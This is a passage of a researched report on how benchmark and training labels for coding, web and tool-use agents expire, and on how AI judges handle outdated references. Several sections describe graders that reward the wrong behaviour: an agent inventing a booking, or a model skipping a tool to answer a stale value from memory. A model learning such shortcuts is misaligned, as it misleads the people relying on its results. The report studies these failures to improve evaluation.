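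Decay also limits which tasks developers can build. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe old repositories with unavailable packages, outdated interfaces and missing system libraries in *BeyondSWE*. They gave an AI agent an empty Ubuntu container and had it install software to resolve one failure at a time until the project's existing tests ran. They turned the successful commands into a build script, then ran the tests five times with and without the reference solution and discarded any task with unstable results.

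This process kept about 1,000 of roughly 7,000 candidate tasks on adapting code to new library versions, and about 800 of 3,000 tasks that need information from other repositories. These figures overstate decay because the checks also remove tests that were always unreliable or never exercised the repair. Some developers avoid the problem by continually collecting new tasks, whose dependencies are still easy to find.

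### Grading 1,929 old patches again

Ding and colleagues provide the best evidence that a stored coding benchmark can stay stable. They used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on SWE-bench tasks and builds on the better ones. The archive holds 6,006 verdicts on 245 versions of the agent. Ding and colleagues regraded 1,929 of the archived patches six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Because the patches were unchanged, only the grading could change a verdict.

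Two of the 1,929 gave mixed results across the three normal runs. Another 23, or 1.19%, disagreed with the archive in all six runs:

| Task | Changed verdicts | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Sphinx tasks | 9 | The tests need a web page, and the new runs had no network |
| One Astropy task | 7 | Maintainers had removed a test from the required list |
| `django-10097` | 7 | Unknown; the changes did not recur on a second machine |

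Only the Astropy verdicts clearly changed because somebody updated a stored label. The list of required tests included `test_compose_roundtrip[]`, but the test runner reported `test_compose_roundtrip[unit0]`, so the grader could never find a match. The maintainers removed the entry in August 2026. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code still loads an older copy of the dataset that includes the entry, so the same patch can pass or fail depending on which copy the grader uses.

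Ding and colleagues next replaced the September 2025 images with rebuilt ones collected in October 2026. The majority verdict changed for 16 of the 1,929 patches, or 0.83%. Eight of these were Astropy patches that failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The old images contained pytest 7.4.0, the program that runs the tests, and the new ones contained an earlier version, 7.1.2. Ding and colleagues did not prove that pytest caused these changes or establish which verdicts were right. If the new verdicts are right, the frozen images had preserved a fault that the rebuild removed.

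The remaining eight changes involved tests that are sensitive to timing or were already unstable.

Updating the grader caused a bigger problem, but it was easy to fix. SWE-bench version 5.0.2 could not read any of the 6,006 archived logs because the older software didn't write the markers that the new version requires around the test output. After Ding and colleagues added the markers, the new grader gave every patch the same result as the old one.

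None of these changes altered the archive's recorded rankings. The best version of the agent had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change for them to tie. The full system also stayed ahead of two simplified ones. Because these margins are wide, the stable rankings are only weak evidence that the order of two models a point apart would also hold.

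The 0.83% is more informative for training, where each verdict counts separately. It is small compared with the faults unrelated to age. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken in some way. But the 0.83% was measured under favourable conditions. The 1,929 patches come from only three projects, and all the tasks belong to SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. SWE-bench's maintainers also still maintain the images. The rate could be much higher for a private set of tasks that nobody has rebuilt for years.

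### A cache that suits only one solution

Many developers now grade without a network connection, which prevents changes on outside servers from affecting the verdict and stops models from downloading the published fix. The grader then needs a local cache of every dependency the tests might use. An easy way to fill the cache is to run the reference solution and save whatever it downloads.

Lego-RL, a training system for coding agents, fills its caches this way, and its documentation warns that a correct fix can fail if it needs a software version that the reference solution doesn't use.

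Ding and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in the Go programming language, chosen because each reference solution changes a dependency. They rebuilt the kind of cache that Lego-RL uses, and the reference solutions passed on all 11 tasks. They then tested 15 AI-written patches that the official grader had accepted. Six failed every run, but passed every run once Ding and colleagues added the dependencies those patches required.

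Half of the failures came from one task, on the program Flipt. Three models had each added a version of the semver library, and the reference solution used neither of those versions. The usual check, that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails, would not have revealed the problem. In training, the grader would have given no reward to correct solutions because they used a different library version from the original developer's.

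Ding and colleagues picked tasks where they expected trouble, so six out of 15 can't be used to estimate how common this is. In another group of four tasks, whose reference solutions change a dependency, the same kind of cache rejected none of nine accepted patches.

They also tested SWE-bench Pro's offline option, which simply disconnects the network and adds no cache. None of 59 accepted Go patches failed. If the true failure rate were $q$ and the patches were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-q)^{59}$. This falls to 5% when

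$$q = 1-0.05^{1/59} \approx 4.95\%$$

So the result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. Ding and colleagues had wanted to rule out a rate of 3%, which would have required 99 patches without a failure.

A grader can avoid the problem by downloading the dependencies a patch declares before it disconnects from the network. With this change, all six rejected patches passed. However, it also gives the model some control over what the grader installs, and Ding and colleagues say developers need to check that incorrect patches still fail.

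### Frozen tests and obsolete code

A fully pinned suite can run for as long as somebody keeps the image and a machine that supports it, but it always tests code against the library versions from when it was made. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for a violin plot using version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The model set the smoothing with `bw=1.5`, but that version replaces `bw` with two new arguments, so the code failed the test. In an environment pinned to an older Seaborn, the same line would have worked, and a training program would have rewarded it.

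The reward in the older environment would have been correct, since someone who maintains a program that uses the old Seaborn needs `bw`. The label becomes misleading when the task doesn't mention a version and the developer wants the model to write code for current libraries. A version number in a coding task serves the same purpose as an as-of date in a question about who runs the Bank of England.

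GitChameleon 2.0 has 328 problems based on changes in 26 Python libraries. Each problem names a library version, and the benchmark runs each answer against hidden tests with exactly that version installed. Most of the versions came out between 2021 and 2023, so the models had probably seen the right interface during training, along with several that were wrong for that version. The best models of mid-2025 solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Many of the errors were easy to correct. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 44% to 68% when it could see the error message from one visible test and try again.

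Luo and colleagues built DepBench, which tests whether an agent can move a project to a newer version of a library. Its tasks come from upgrades that automated programs proposed to open-source projects. One program proposed moving the js-wacz project from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 of `glob`, a library that finds files by name. A developer had to replace `glob.sync` with `globSync` before the upgrade would work.

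Luo and colleagues had looked at BeyondSWE's upgrade tasks and found one whose code change actually reorganised a scoring program and had nothing to do with an upgrade. To keep such tasks out, they required four results from every candidate:

| Library | Developers' repair | New tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | No | Pass |
| New | No | Yes | Fail |
| New | Yes | Yes | Pass |
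| Old | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The second row shows that the upgrade causes a failure, and the third shows that the repair fixes it. The condition in the last row excludes tasks in which the repair would pass without the upgrade. In js-wacz, code that calls `globSync` cannot run on the old version of `glob`, so the task qualifies. Only 203 of 4,660 candidates met all four conditions.

The best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 100 of the 203 tasks, but the same model solved only 70 in Claude Code. A common failure was to update some of the affected files and miss others. Companies have released stronger models since, but the design matters more here than the scores, because the tests reward an agent for no longer using the old interface.

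DepBench also freezes its environments, so its tasks will still use version 10.3.3 of `glob` as the new version after later releases replace it. This doesn't matter for teaching or measuring the skill of upgrading, but the tasks won't keep a model's knowledge of `glob` up to date.

It is unknown how much harm frozen test suites do in training. None of these studies trained one model on old environments and another on current ones, then compared how often each wrote obsolete code.

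### Training a model to follow new documentation

Developers can also train a model to use whatever documentation it receives, so that it depends less on the library versions it remembers. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) tests this with invented updates, because real ones would soon have appeared in the training data of newer models. GPT-4 generated 161 updates to 54 functions in seven Python packages, such as a `reverse` option for a sorting function, and wrote 670 programming tasks that call for them.

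The main measure counts a solution only if it passes the tests with the updated function and fails at least one with the old function. Checking only that the code calls the function would not be enough, because a model could call it in the old way. Training small models on an update's documentation did not help them use the update, but putting the documentation in the prompt did, and so did training on examples of the update in use.

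In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models pay more attention to documentation in the prompt. They collected real changes from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, and had GPT-4 write matching code for the old and new versions. Human experts checked the pairs, leaving about 2,000 training examples. The model received the old code, the target version and a description of the change, and had to write the new code.

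The reward came from comparing text, without running any tests. Let $s$ be the similarity between the model's code and the stored code, from 0 to 1, based on how many edits would turn one into the other. The reward for correctness was

$$R = \begin{cases} 3.5\,s - 1.5 & \text{if the code has valid syntax}\\ -2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A perfect match earned 2. The model also gained or lost 1 point for following the required answer format.

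Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on a corrected version of CodeUpdateArena, with the documentation in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 67.3% of the tasks on its first attempt before training with ReCode and 78.7% afterwards, slightly more than a reasoning model with over four times as many parameters that had not had this training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the stored code, reached only 69.4%. It also did more damage to general programming ability. On HumanEval+, a set of ordinary coding problems, the original model scored 84.1%, the fine-tuned model about 70%, and the model trained with ReCode 81.7%.

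When Wu and colleagues removed partial credit and gave the higher reward only for an exact match, the gain on CodeUpdateArena under GRPO shrank from 7.4 points to 1.1. They suggest that often no attempt in a group matched exactly, so GRPO had no difference in reward to learn from.

Rewarding similarity also has a weakness, because a correct migration written in the model's own way scores lower than a near-copy of the stored code with a fatal mistake in one argument. The stored code is a reference answer, and it will expire when NumPy or PyTorch next changes the functions it uses. The trained skill may last longer than the labels, since the model got better at handling invented updates it had never seen, using only the documentation provided.

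## What happens to tasks graded on live websites and tools?

A task on a live website or tool can expire at any time, because the task's developer doesn't control the site or tool. By 2025, 47% of a sample of web tasks from 2023 were invalid or had an outdated recorded solution. In a 2026 test of live tools, two-thirds of the calls that still worked returned something different from the stored result.

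Developers can't freeze someone else's website the way they can pin a coding task's container. Some build their own sites instead, some write graders that look up the current facts, and some check their tasks by hand from time to time.

### Three ways a site can break a task

These tasks are for web agents, models that operate a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. The agent gets a starting page and a goal, and a grader decides afterwards whether it succeeded.

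- **The goal becomes impossible.** One task asks for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, and no site will book a room for dates in the past. A site can also remove the feature that a task needs.
- **The stored answer changes.** If a task asks for the price of a product and the shop raises it, an agent that reads the page correctly gets no reward.
- **The page structure changes.** Mind2Web-Live, a set of web tasks, checks whether the agent reached certain web addresses or page elements. If the site changes an address, an agent can do everything the user asked and still fail.

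A task whose goal has become impossible should earn zero on every attempt, so it gives GRPO no training signal and only wastes computing time. The exception is when a lenient grader rewards an agent for inventing a booking. A changed answer causes both false negatives and false positives, while a changed page structure mostly causes false negatives.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, on the live sites. They judged 47% to be invalid or to have an outdated reference trajectory, the stored sequence of steps that once completed the task.

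That figure combines two problems of different severity. A task with an outdated trajectory may still be possible by another route, and a grader that checks only the outcome could still use it. Mind2Web also runs on saved copies of pages, where the old steps still work, so its labels expire only when a developer runs the tasks on the live web.

Xue and colleagues then built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote another 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They promised to replace any task that later expires with one of similar difficulty.

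### WebVoyager's shrinking task list

WebVoyager came out in 2024 with 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. AI companies often cite it when they release a web agent. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebVoyager's creators have not kept it up to date, so each group that uses it decides which tasks to repair and which to drop.

*RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) both tested small agents, but the first kept 588 tasks and the second kept 536. The table lists their agents alongside some from Akkil and colleagues' audit, and alongside Fara-7B, an earlier small agent whose score *RMSWeb* quotes.

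| Agent | Tasks scored | Tasks left out | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | None | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | 3 | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 8, as "invalid" | 85.8% |
| Fara-7B | 595 | 48, as impossible | 73.5% |
| Browser Use | 588 | 55, as "impossible" | 89% |
| RMSWeb, 8B model | 588 | 55, as outdated | 86.4% |
| MiniWebAgent | 536 | 107, for three reasons | 65.5% |
| OpenAI Operator | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

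To test their agent, MiniWebAgent, Pham-Dinh and colleagues started from Fara-7B's task list, which leaves out 48 tasks. They removed 43 more on the Cambridge Dictionary site because it blocked their browser on nearly every visit. They also dropped 16 tasks because they had run them with the original wording from 2023 and 2024, which Fara-7B's developers had since updated.

They also ran an alternative version of their own agent on both the full set and the shortened one. It scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536, a difference of almost nine points that came entirely from the choice of tasks. The judge accepted its work on 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so some of those were probably still possible.

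The Cambridge Dictionary tasks had not expired. Liu and colleagues kept all 43 and ran them separately after finding that the site's defences reacted to how their browser identified itself. Whether a site blocks an agent depends partly on the tester's set-up, and a blocked task can still have a valid label.

Akkil and colleagues reported that many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use had called impossible were only difficult. They didn't count how many. They also work mostly for Emergence AI, which makes the competing Agent-E, so they had an interest in the result. But the number of tasks is large enough to matter. If an agent has a success rate of $s$ on the tasks that remain after removing $k$ out of $N$, its rate on the full set must satisfy

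$$\frac{s(N-k)}{N} \;\le\; s_{\text{full}} \;\le\; \frac{s(N-k)+k}{N}$$

Browser Use scored 89% with 55 of the 643 tasks missing, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 81% to 90%. The 89% figure is fairer if the missing tasks were all impossible, but it overstates the agent's performance if many were only hard.

### Repairs that change the difficulty

Some groups reworded tasks instead of dropping them. One WebVoyager task asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating. Akkil and colleagues found that Skyvern's developers had changed this to at least 4.5 stars. The original task was harder because perfect ratings are much rarer, and finding one often means going through several pages of search results.

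More than 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates, and many have passed. Agent-E's developers moved the dates forward by eight months. Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved the 2023 and 2024 dates in 64 travel tasks forward by three years. Other groups didn't explain how they handled the dates. The choice of new date affects a task's difficulty because many booking sites make the agent click through a calendar one month at a time, so a date ten months away takes more steps than one next week.

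To avoid this, Akkil and colleagues wrote the dates as formulas. The hotel stay in Bali now always begins 20 days after the test and ends 24 days after it, so an agent tested in March has to go through about as many calendar pages as one tested in October. This changed the task slightly, because the original stay was three nights and the new one is four. They also replaced "open now" in a search for locksmiths with "open at 10.00AM", so that the answer no longer depends on the time of the test.

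Akkil and colleagues' revised set has 535 tasks. OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. The gap is a poor measure of expiry because Akkil and colleagues had also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and marked a task as failed if the agent found the answer on a different site.

They recommend formally removing tasks that become impossible and recalculating all earlier scores. That would keep the scores comparable, but only if every developer had published results for each task. Several developers did not even publish how many tasks they used.

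### Replaying 246 recorded tasks

Agents also use tools without a browser. Many do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to send requests to outside services such as databases, weather services and code repositories. Each service runs an MCP server, and each request is known as a call.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) made the tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* by giving an agent a goal on live servers and recording every call and result when it succeeded. The stored label is a list of effects that any solution must produce, such as a call to a suitable tool or a specific value in a result.

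To measure how fast these recordings go out of date, they chose up to three tasks per server, 246 in all, covering 100 servers. A program repeated the recorded calls on the live servers, with no language model involved, and put each call into one of these classes:

- **Identical:** the live result matches the recording.
- **Drifted:** the call succeeds but returns something different.
- **Schema drift:** the call fails because the tool's interface has changed.
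- **State decay:** the call fails because the data it needs has disappeared.
- **Unresolved:** the call fails for a reason the program can't identify.

The program never sent more than one request at a time to the same server. Otherwise, Kamiński and colleagues would have mistaken failures caused by their own requests for decay. In an earlier trial, they had lost nine of ten Wikipedia recordings because their simultaneous requests exceeded the site's limits.

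The 246 tasks contained 1,326 calls. The program skipped 28 because they would have changed stored data, and set aside 40 because the researchers lacked a password or file. Another 320 were unresolved. That left 938 calls, on 113 servers, that the program could classify. Of these, 33% were identical, 67% had drifted, and four calls (0.4%) were broken, meaning schema drift or state decay. All four were on servers for maps and weather.

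The unresolved calls make the true rate of breakage uncertain. The program retried each failed call only once, so it couldn't distinguish a server that had closed for good from one that was briefly unavailable. If all 320 were permanently broken, the rate would be

$$\frac{4+320}{938+320} \approx 26\%$$

Even in that extreme case, drifted calls would outnumber broken ones by about two to one.

The results varied widely by subject:

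| Type of server | Calls | Identical | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% | 10% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% | 42% |
| Maps and weather | 30 | 27% | 60% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% | 74% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% | 75% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% | 81% |

Developer tools returned identical results most often, probably because much of their content is versioned and people rarely rewrite an old version. Law servers supplied 46% of the calls, largely from one publisher. Some of that publisher's servers returned the same results every time, while others almost never did. Without the law servers, just under 40% of calls would have returned identical results, so the law servers don't explain most of the drift.

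These are shares of calls, and the share of wrong verdicts could be much lower, because a result can differ in a detail that the task never uses, such as the order of a list. Kamiński and colleagues did not measure how many verdicts would change. But a task often needs several calls, so there are several chances for a relevant result to change.

### Why silent change is worse than an error

When a call to a website or tool fails, the training program receives an error message. A developer can count the errors, try again later or drop the task without knowing the correct answer. Even if nobody notices the errors, a tool that always fails usually does no more harm than an impossible task, because all attempts score zero.

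When a tool call's result has changed since the answer was stored, nothing warns of the change. Suppose the task is to count a project's open bug reports, and the stored answer is 41 but there are now 44. In six of eight attempts, the model uses the tool and answers 44. In the other two, it skips the tool and answers 41 from memory. The six correct attempts earn a reward of 0, and the two outdated ones earn 1.

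The average reward is 0.25, so GRPO makes the tool-using attempts less likely and the attempts from memory more likely. In the training log, the task looks like an ordinary one that the model solves a quarter of the time, so a filter that removes tasks with no successes would keep it.

Errors also lower an agent's score if the grader treats them as the agent's fault. Akkil and colleagues found that the developers of Agent-E and another agent, Wilbur, had counted blocked pages and server failures as failed tasks. A developer who has kept the error messages can correct the score afterwards. If the reference answer is out of date, though, correcting the score requires finding out what the right answer was on the day of the test.

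Kamiński and colleagues avoid both problems by testing agents against the recordings. Each call an agent makes returns the stored response, so two agents tested months apart see the same data. But the recording covers only the calls made in the original run, so an agent that takes a new route gets an error and fails, even if that route would have worked on the live server.

### Building a private copy of the web

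An agent can click anywhere on a self-hosted site, unlike in a recording. The developer controls the content, so goals stay possible and answers stay correct. The grader can also read the site's database or request log instead of inferring from the page what happened.

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses this control to study interface changes alone. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different periods of web design. One old version has the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one has pop-up advertisements. Running the same 231 goals on all six versions makes 1,386 tasks. Because the answers are also the same in every version, the label can't explain why an agent succeeds on one version and fails on another.

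In one study, text-based agents trained on a single version of a site performed poorly on the others. Training on successful runs from several versions, including the agent's written plans and notes, raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 20.4% to 37.7%. So freezing a site keeps the label valid but can leave the agent dependent on one layout. Varying the layout reduces that risk without changing any answers.

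Copies can take a lot of storage and work. The Wikipedia copy in WebArena, an older self-hosted test, needs 89 GB. Ishmam and Marino kept their sites small by having all the versions share one underlying program. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had an AI agent write the code for MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked sites, but six people still spent about a month on the sites at eight hours a week each (roughly 200 hours in total), and another three months writing 369 tasks.

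Private sites also change when their owners improve them. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had recorded a person completing each of the 369 tasks, but 67 recordings were out of date by the time they tested their graders, because somebody had changed the site, its data or the task. The advantage over the live web is that the people who needed to know about the changes had made them themselves.

Another objection is that skills learned on artificial sites may not work on real ones. The evidence from MiniWeb is mixed. Training a small model on short exercises there lowered its WebVoyager score from 45.5% to 32.8%. Pham-Dinh and colleagues attribute this to the model having practised single skills but not how to combine them into a whole task. When a second, untrained copy of the model planned each task and passed the trained copy one step at a time, the same training raised the score from 59.9% to 65.5%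 on WebVoyager and from 21.8% to 33.9% on Online-Mind2Web.

### Checking the pages an agent cites

A grader that checks the agent's evidence doesn't need a stored answer. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang et al., 2025) uses this approach for 130 long research tasks. One task is to find five pieces of IKEA furniture that meet certain requirements and fit a budget. The catalogue keeps changing, so any fixed list of products would go out of date, but the requirements stay the same.

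The grader is a program written for that task. It uses a language model to extract each product, price and web address from the agent's answer. It then opens the cited page and checks whether the page supports the claim. The individual checks form a tree, and each check at the bottom scores 0 or 1. Some checks are critical, meaning that failing one fails the whole branch. For a point $v$ in the tree, let $K$ be the critical checks directly below it and $N$ the others. Its score is

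$$s(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any check in } K \text{ scores below } 1\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{|N|}\displaystyle\sum_{u\in N}s(u) & \text{if all of } K \text{ pass and } N \text{ is not empty}\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the budget is critical and the five products are not, an answer with four suitable products within the budget scores 0.8, and one with five suitable products over the budget scores 0.

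In a human review, 99% of the grader's decisions were correct. But the tasks and graders took at least 1,000 hours to make, or nearly eight hours per task. Each answer also needs an average of 34 separate checks, and up to 357 for the largest task, so a training run that produces thousands of answers per step would need at least tens of thousands of checks per step.

This method handles changing answers well, but it relies on the cited page being accurate. An agent that cites an old article for an outdated fact can pass unless the task requires recent evidence. A correct answer can also fail if a shop changes a price after the agent reads the page but before the grader does.

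### Checking the tasks by hand

In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) present KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the live web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide show. They rejected saved pages because these would limit the sources an agent could find. Instead, they tried to choose tasks whose facts are stable and appear on more than one site.

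Some of the graders still depend on particular pages. Gill and colleagues listed 23 web addresses and 20 tasks with answers taken from websites, and they promise to check these by hand regularly. They will also run automatic checks alongside the manual ones, and switch to them only if they are consistently accurate. If a site changes enough to affect a task, they will update the task or substitute a similar one, publish a new version of the set and archive the old one.

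This approach adds the least work of the three to a finished set, since most of the tasks need no regular check, although making each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work. Its weakness is that answers can go out of date between checks. The policy doesn't specify an interval, but if checks were six months apart and an answer changed at a random moment, the outdated answer would stay in use for three months on average.

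The archive shows which tasks and answers produced an old score. It doesn't preserve the websites, so a developer who downloads last year's version can read the tasks but may no longer be able to run them.

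## Can an AI judge tell that an answer is out of date?

An AI judge can often catch an outdated answer if it has both the old document and the one that replaced it. In a test on internet standards, two judges each caught 23 of 24 outdated answers that way. When they also received a record that listed the old standards as still in force, one caught only 9 and the other caught 1.

Judges go out of date too. Their knowledge stops at a fixed date, they can be less accurate on answers from newer models, and the companies that run them sometimes change or withdraw them.

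### What a judge has to go on

A judge that receives only a question and an answer has to rely on what it learned in training. That knowledge ends at the training cutoff, the date of the newest material the model learned from. A judge with a 2025 cutoff would have learned that Tim Cook runs Apple, and could mark the newer answer, "John Ternus", wrong.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a way to write such questions. A program picks a paragraph of law that changed after the cutoff and checks that the change was substantive, such as a new deadline or amount. A language model then writes a case dated after the cutoff. The study is about models that answer legal questions, but a judge with the same cutoff would have the same gap.

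A judge given a reference answer doesn't need to have learned the fact, but it will grade incorrectly if it follows an expired reference. Documents let a judge work out which answer is current if they include the newer answer.

### Refreshed references and older judges

Correcting an expired reference may not be enough, because the judge might not follow the new one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with 13 judges and about 3,450 questions from four sets. They replaced each reference with a different answer and told the judge to grade answers against the reference it received.

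Lee and colleagues made the replacements in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type, so a question about the best goalkeeper might get the name of someone who had never played football. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which the researchers kept only if none of the 13 judges accepted it as correct.

Each judge then marked two answers, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. It did this once with each reference. If $A_o$ is its accuracy with the original references and $A_s$ its accuracy with the swapped ones, the gap is

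$$G = A_o - A_s$$

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. The table gives the gap in percentage points for four of the judges on two of the question sets.

| Judge | Natural Questions, random | Natural Questions, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
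| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The gap almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, and went wrong mainly when the reference contradicted what they had learned. This conflict appeared in some judges' reasoning. One question asked about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was "Bing Russell". The judge noted that this was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the answer that matched the reference.

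An AI judge trained on older data can follow that data instead of an updated reference answer. Suppose a developer changes the reference answer for the world's most populous country from China to India, but the judge was trained on data from when China had the most people. While the reference was out of date, the judge agreed with it, so its verdicts looked reliable. Once the reference is corrected, the judge may start rejecting correct answers.

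The effect on training depends on how the judge marks the old answer. With random swaps on Natural Questions, GPT-4o rejected 73% of the answers that matched the new reference, but accepted only 8% of those matching the old one. So usually neither answer would be rewarded, and GRPO would have no training signal. Training would push the model towards the old answer only in the rarer cases where the judge accepted China and rejected India.

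Random swaps exaggerate the risk, because when a real answer changes, the new one is usually believable. The plausible swaps are a better guide, and their gaps are much smaller. Gaps were smallest for facts that change fast, perhaps because models learn these less firmly. The risk is probably greatest for facts that stay the same for decades and then change once, such as which country has the most people. But every swapped reference in these two tests was false, so Lee and colleagues did not measure how judges treat a real update.

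Changing the instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference cut its gap on Natural Questions from 37.3 points to 22.5 for random swaps, but only from 13.0 to 11.2 for plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step narrowed the gap for plausible swaps to 8.1 but widened it for random swaps to 40.3. Changing the judge helped more, since GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen had little trouble with plausible swaps. Larger models were not reliably better.

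### Forty-eight replaced internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments), many of which set technical standards for the internet. A public index records which RFCs have replaced earlier ones, and when. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used 48 of these replacements to test whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. Because the publisher keeps the index, no one had to label the answers.

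Each question asks which document specifies a given subject on a given date, and each answer cites one RFC. Each replacement of one RFC by another has four matched items. The examples below use illustrative years and RFC 2821, an email standard that RFC 5321 replaced in 2008.

| Item | What the answer cites | Example | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old standard, for a date after its replacement | RFC 2821 for 2010 | No |
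| Control | The new standard, for the same date | RFC 5321 for 2010 | Yes |
| Date control | The old standard, for a date before the new one existed | RFC 2821 for 2005 | Yes |
| Decoy | A different old standard, which a newer one updated but did not replace | RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updated | Yes |

Shah and colleagues gave the judge the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both standards. They had removed every sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge objected that another standard had replaced the cited one.

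In some runs the judges also received a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, three judges caught all 48 faults and the fourth caught 47. This is weak evidence of skill, because a program that looked up each standard in the record would have caught all 48.

Shah and colleagues then removed 24 of the 48 links from the record at random, so for each of those the record now listed the old standard as in force. The lookup program would miss all 24 faults, but the judges still had both texts and could have caught every one. The table shows how many they caught with no record, and with the faulty record presented in four ways.

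| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" wording, the judge passed the answer without objection. The pattern held when Shah and colleagues removed a different random set of links, which shared 12 links with the first set. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0.

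The wording "no replacement recorded" is true because it describes only what the record contains, but it helped the judge catch few of the outdated answers it had started to miss. A record can therefore mislead a judge by omission, even when every statement in it is true.

The judges may not have reported that the record and the texts disagreed because the reply form gave them no way to do so. Shah and colleagues added that option in a later run. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. So the missing option explains many of the faults that Gemini passed without comment, but few of those that the other judges did.

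### What a warning restored, and what it cost

When Shah and colleagues warned the judges that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 went back to catching almost exactly as many as they had from the texts alone. Claude did too, but it had lost only eight catches, and its improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered five of its 13 lost catches. Labelling the record as an unverified note from an automated tool had a similar effect, though it helped Gemini and Gemma less.

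The false alarms also returned with the warning. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had flagged none of the 48 decoys when the faulty record was presented as authoritative, but with the warning they flagged six and eight respectively, the same as with the texts alone. The record was right about every decoy, so weighing it against the texts should not have led a judge to flag more of them. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

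With the warning, GPT-5.5 caught 47 of the 48 faults, 14 more than without it, but it also raised eight more false alarms on the 48 decoys. The warning will therefore cause more errors than it prevents if a set contains more than 1.75 (14/8) decoy-like answers for every outdated one. That figure assumes that half the replacements are missing from the record. With a more complete record, the warning would prevent fewer errors.

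The judges also relied on how much the two documents looked alike. Every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer standard. For the 15 faults where the title had changed, Gemma caught only two from the texts alone, and Claude seven. RFCs often repeat the title and much of the abstract of the RFC they replace, which makes this test easier than many real cases, such as a contract amendment that looks nothing like the contract it changes. Some of the flagged decoys are debatable. For example, all four judges flagged RFC 6810, but a reader might reasonably prefer to cite RFC 8210, which defines a newer version of the same protocol.

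The drop in catches is large and consistent, but it comes from 36 different links in one collection. Its size can depend heavily on which links are missing. In an earlier pilot with a different set of removed links, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts. Shah and colleagues also removed links at random, whereas a real record is more likely to lack the newest changes.

The judges also had the advantage of seeing the newer document, which was included in the test. In the pilot, when Gemini received only the citation, it objected to all 24 faults but gave the right reason for just 11.

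### Date controls

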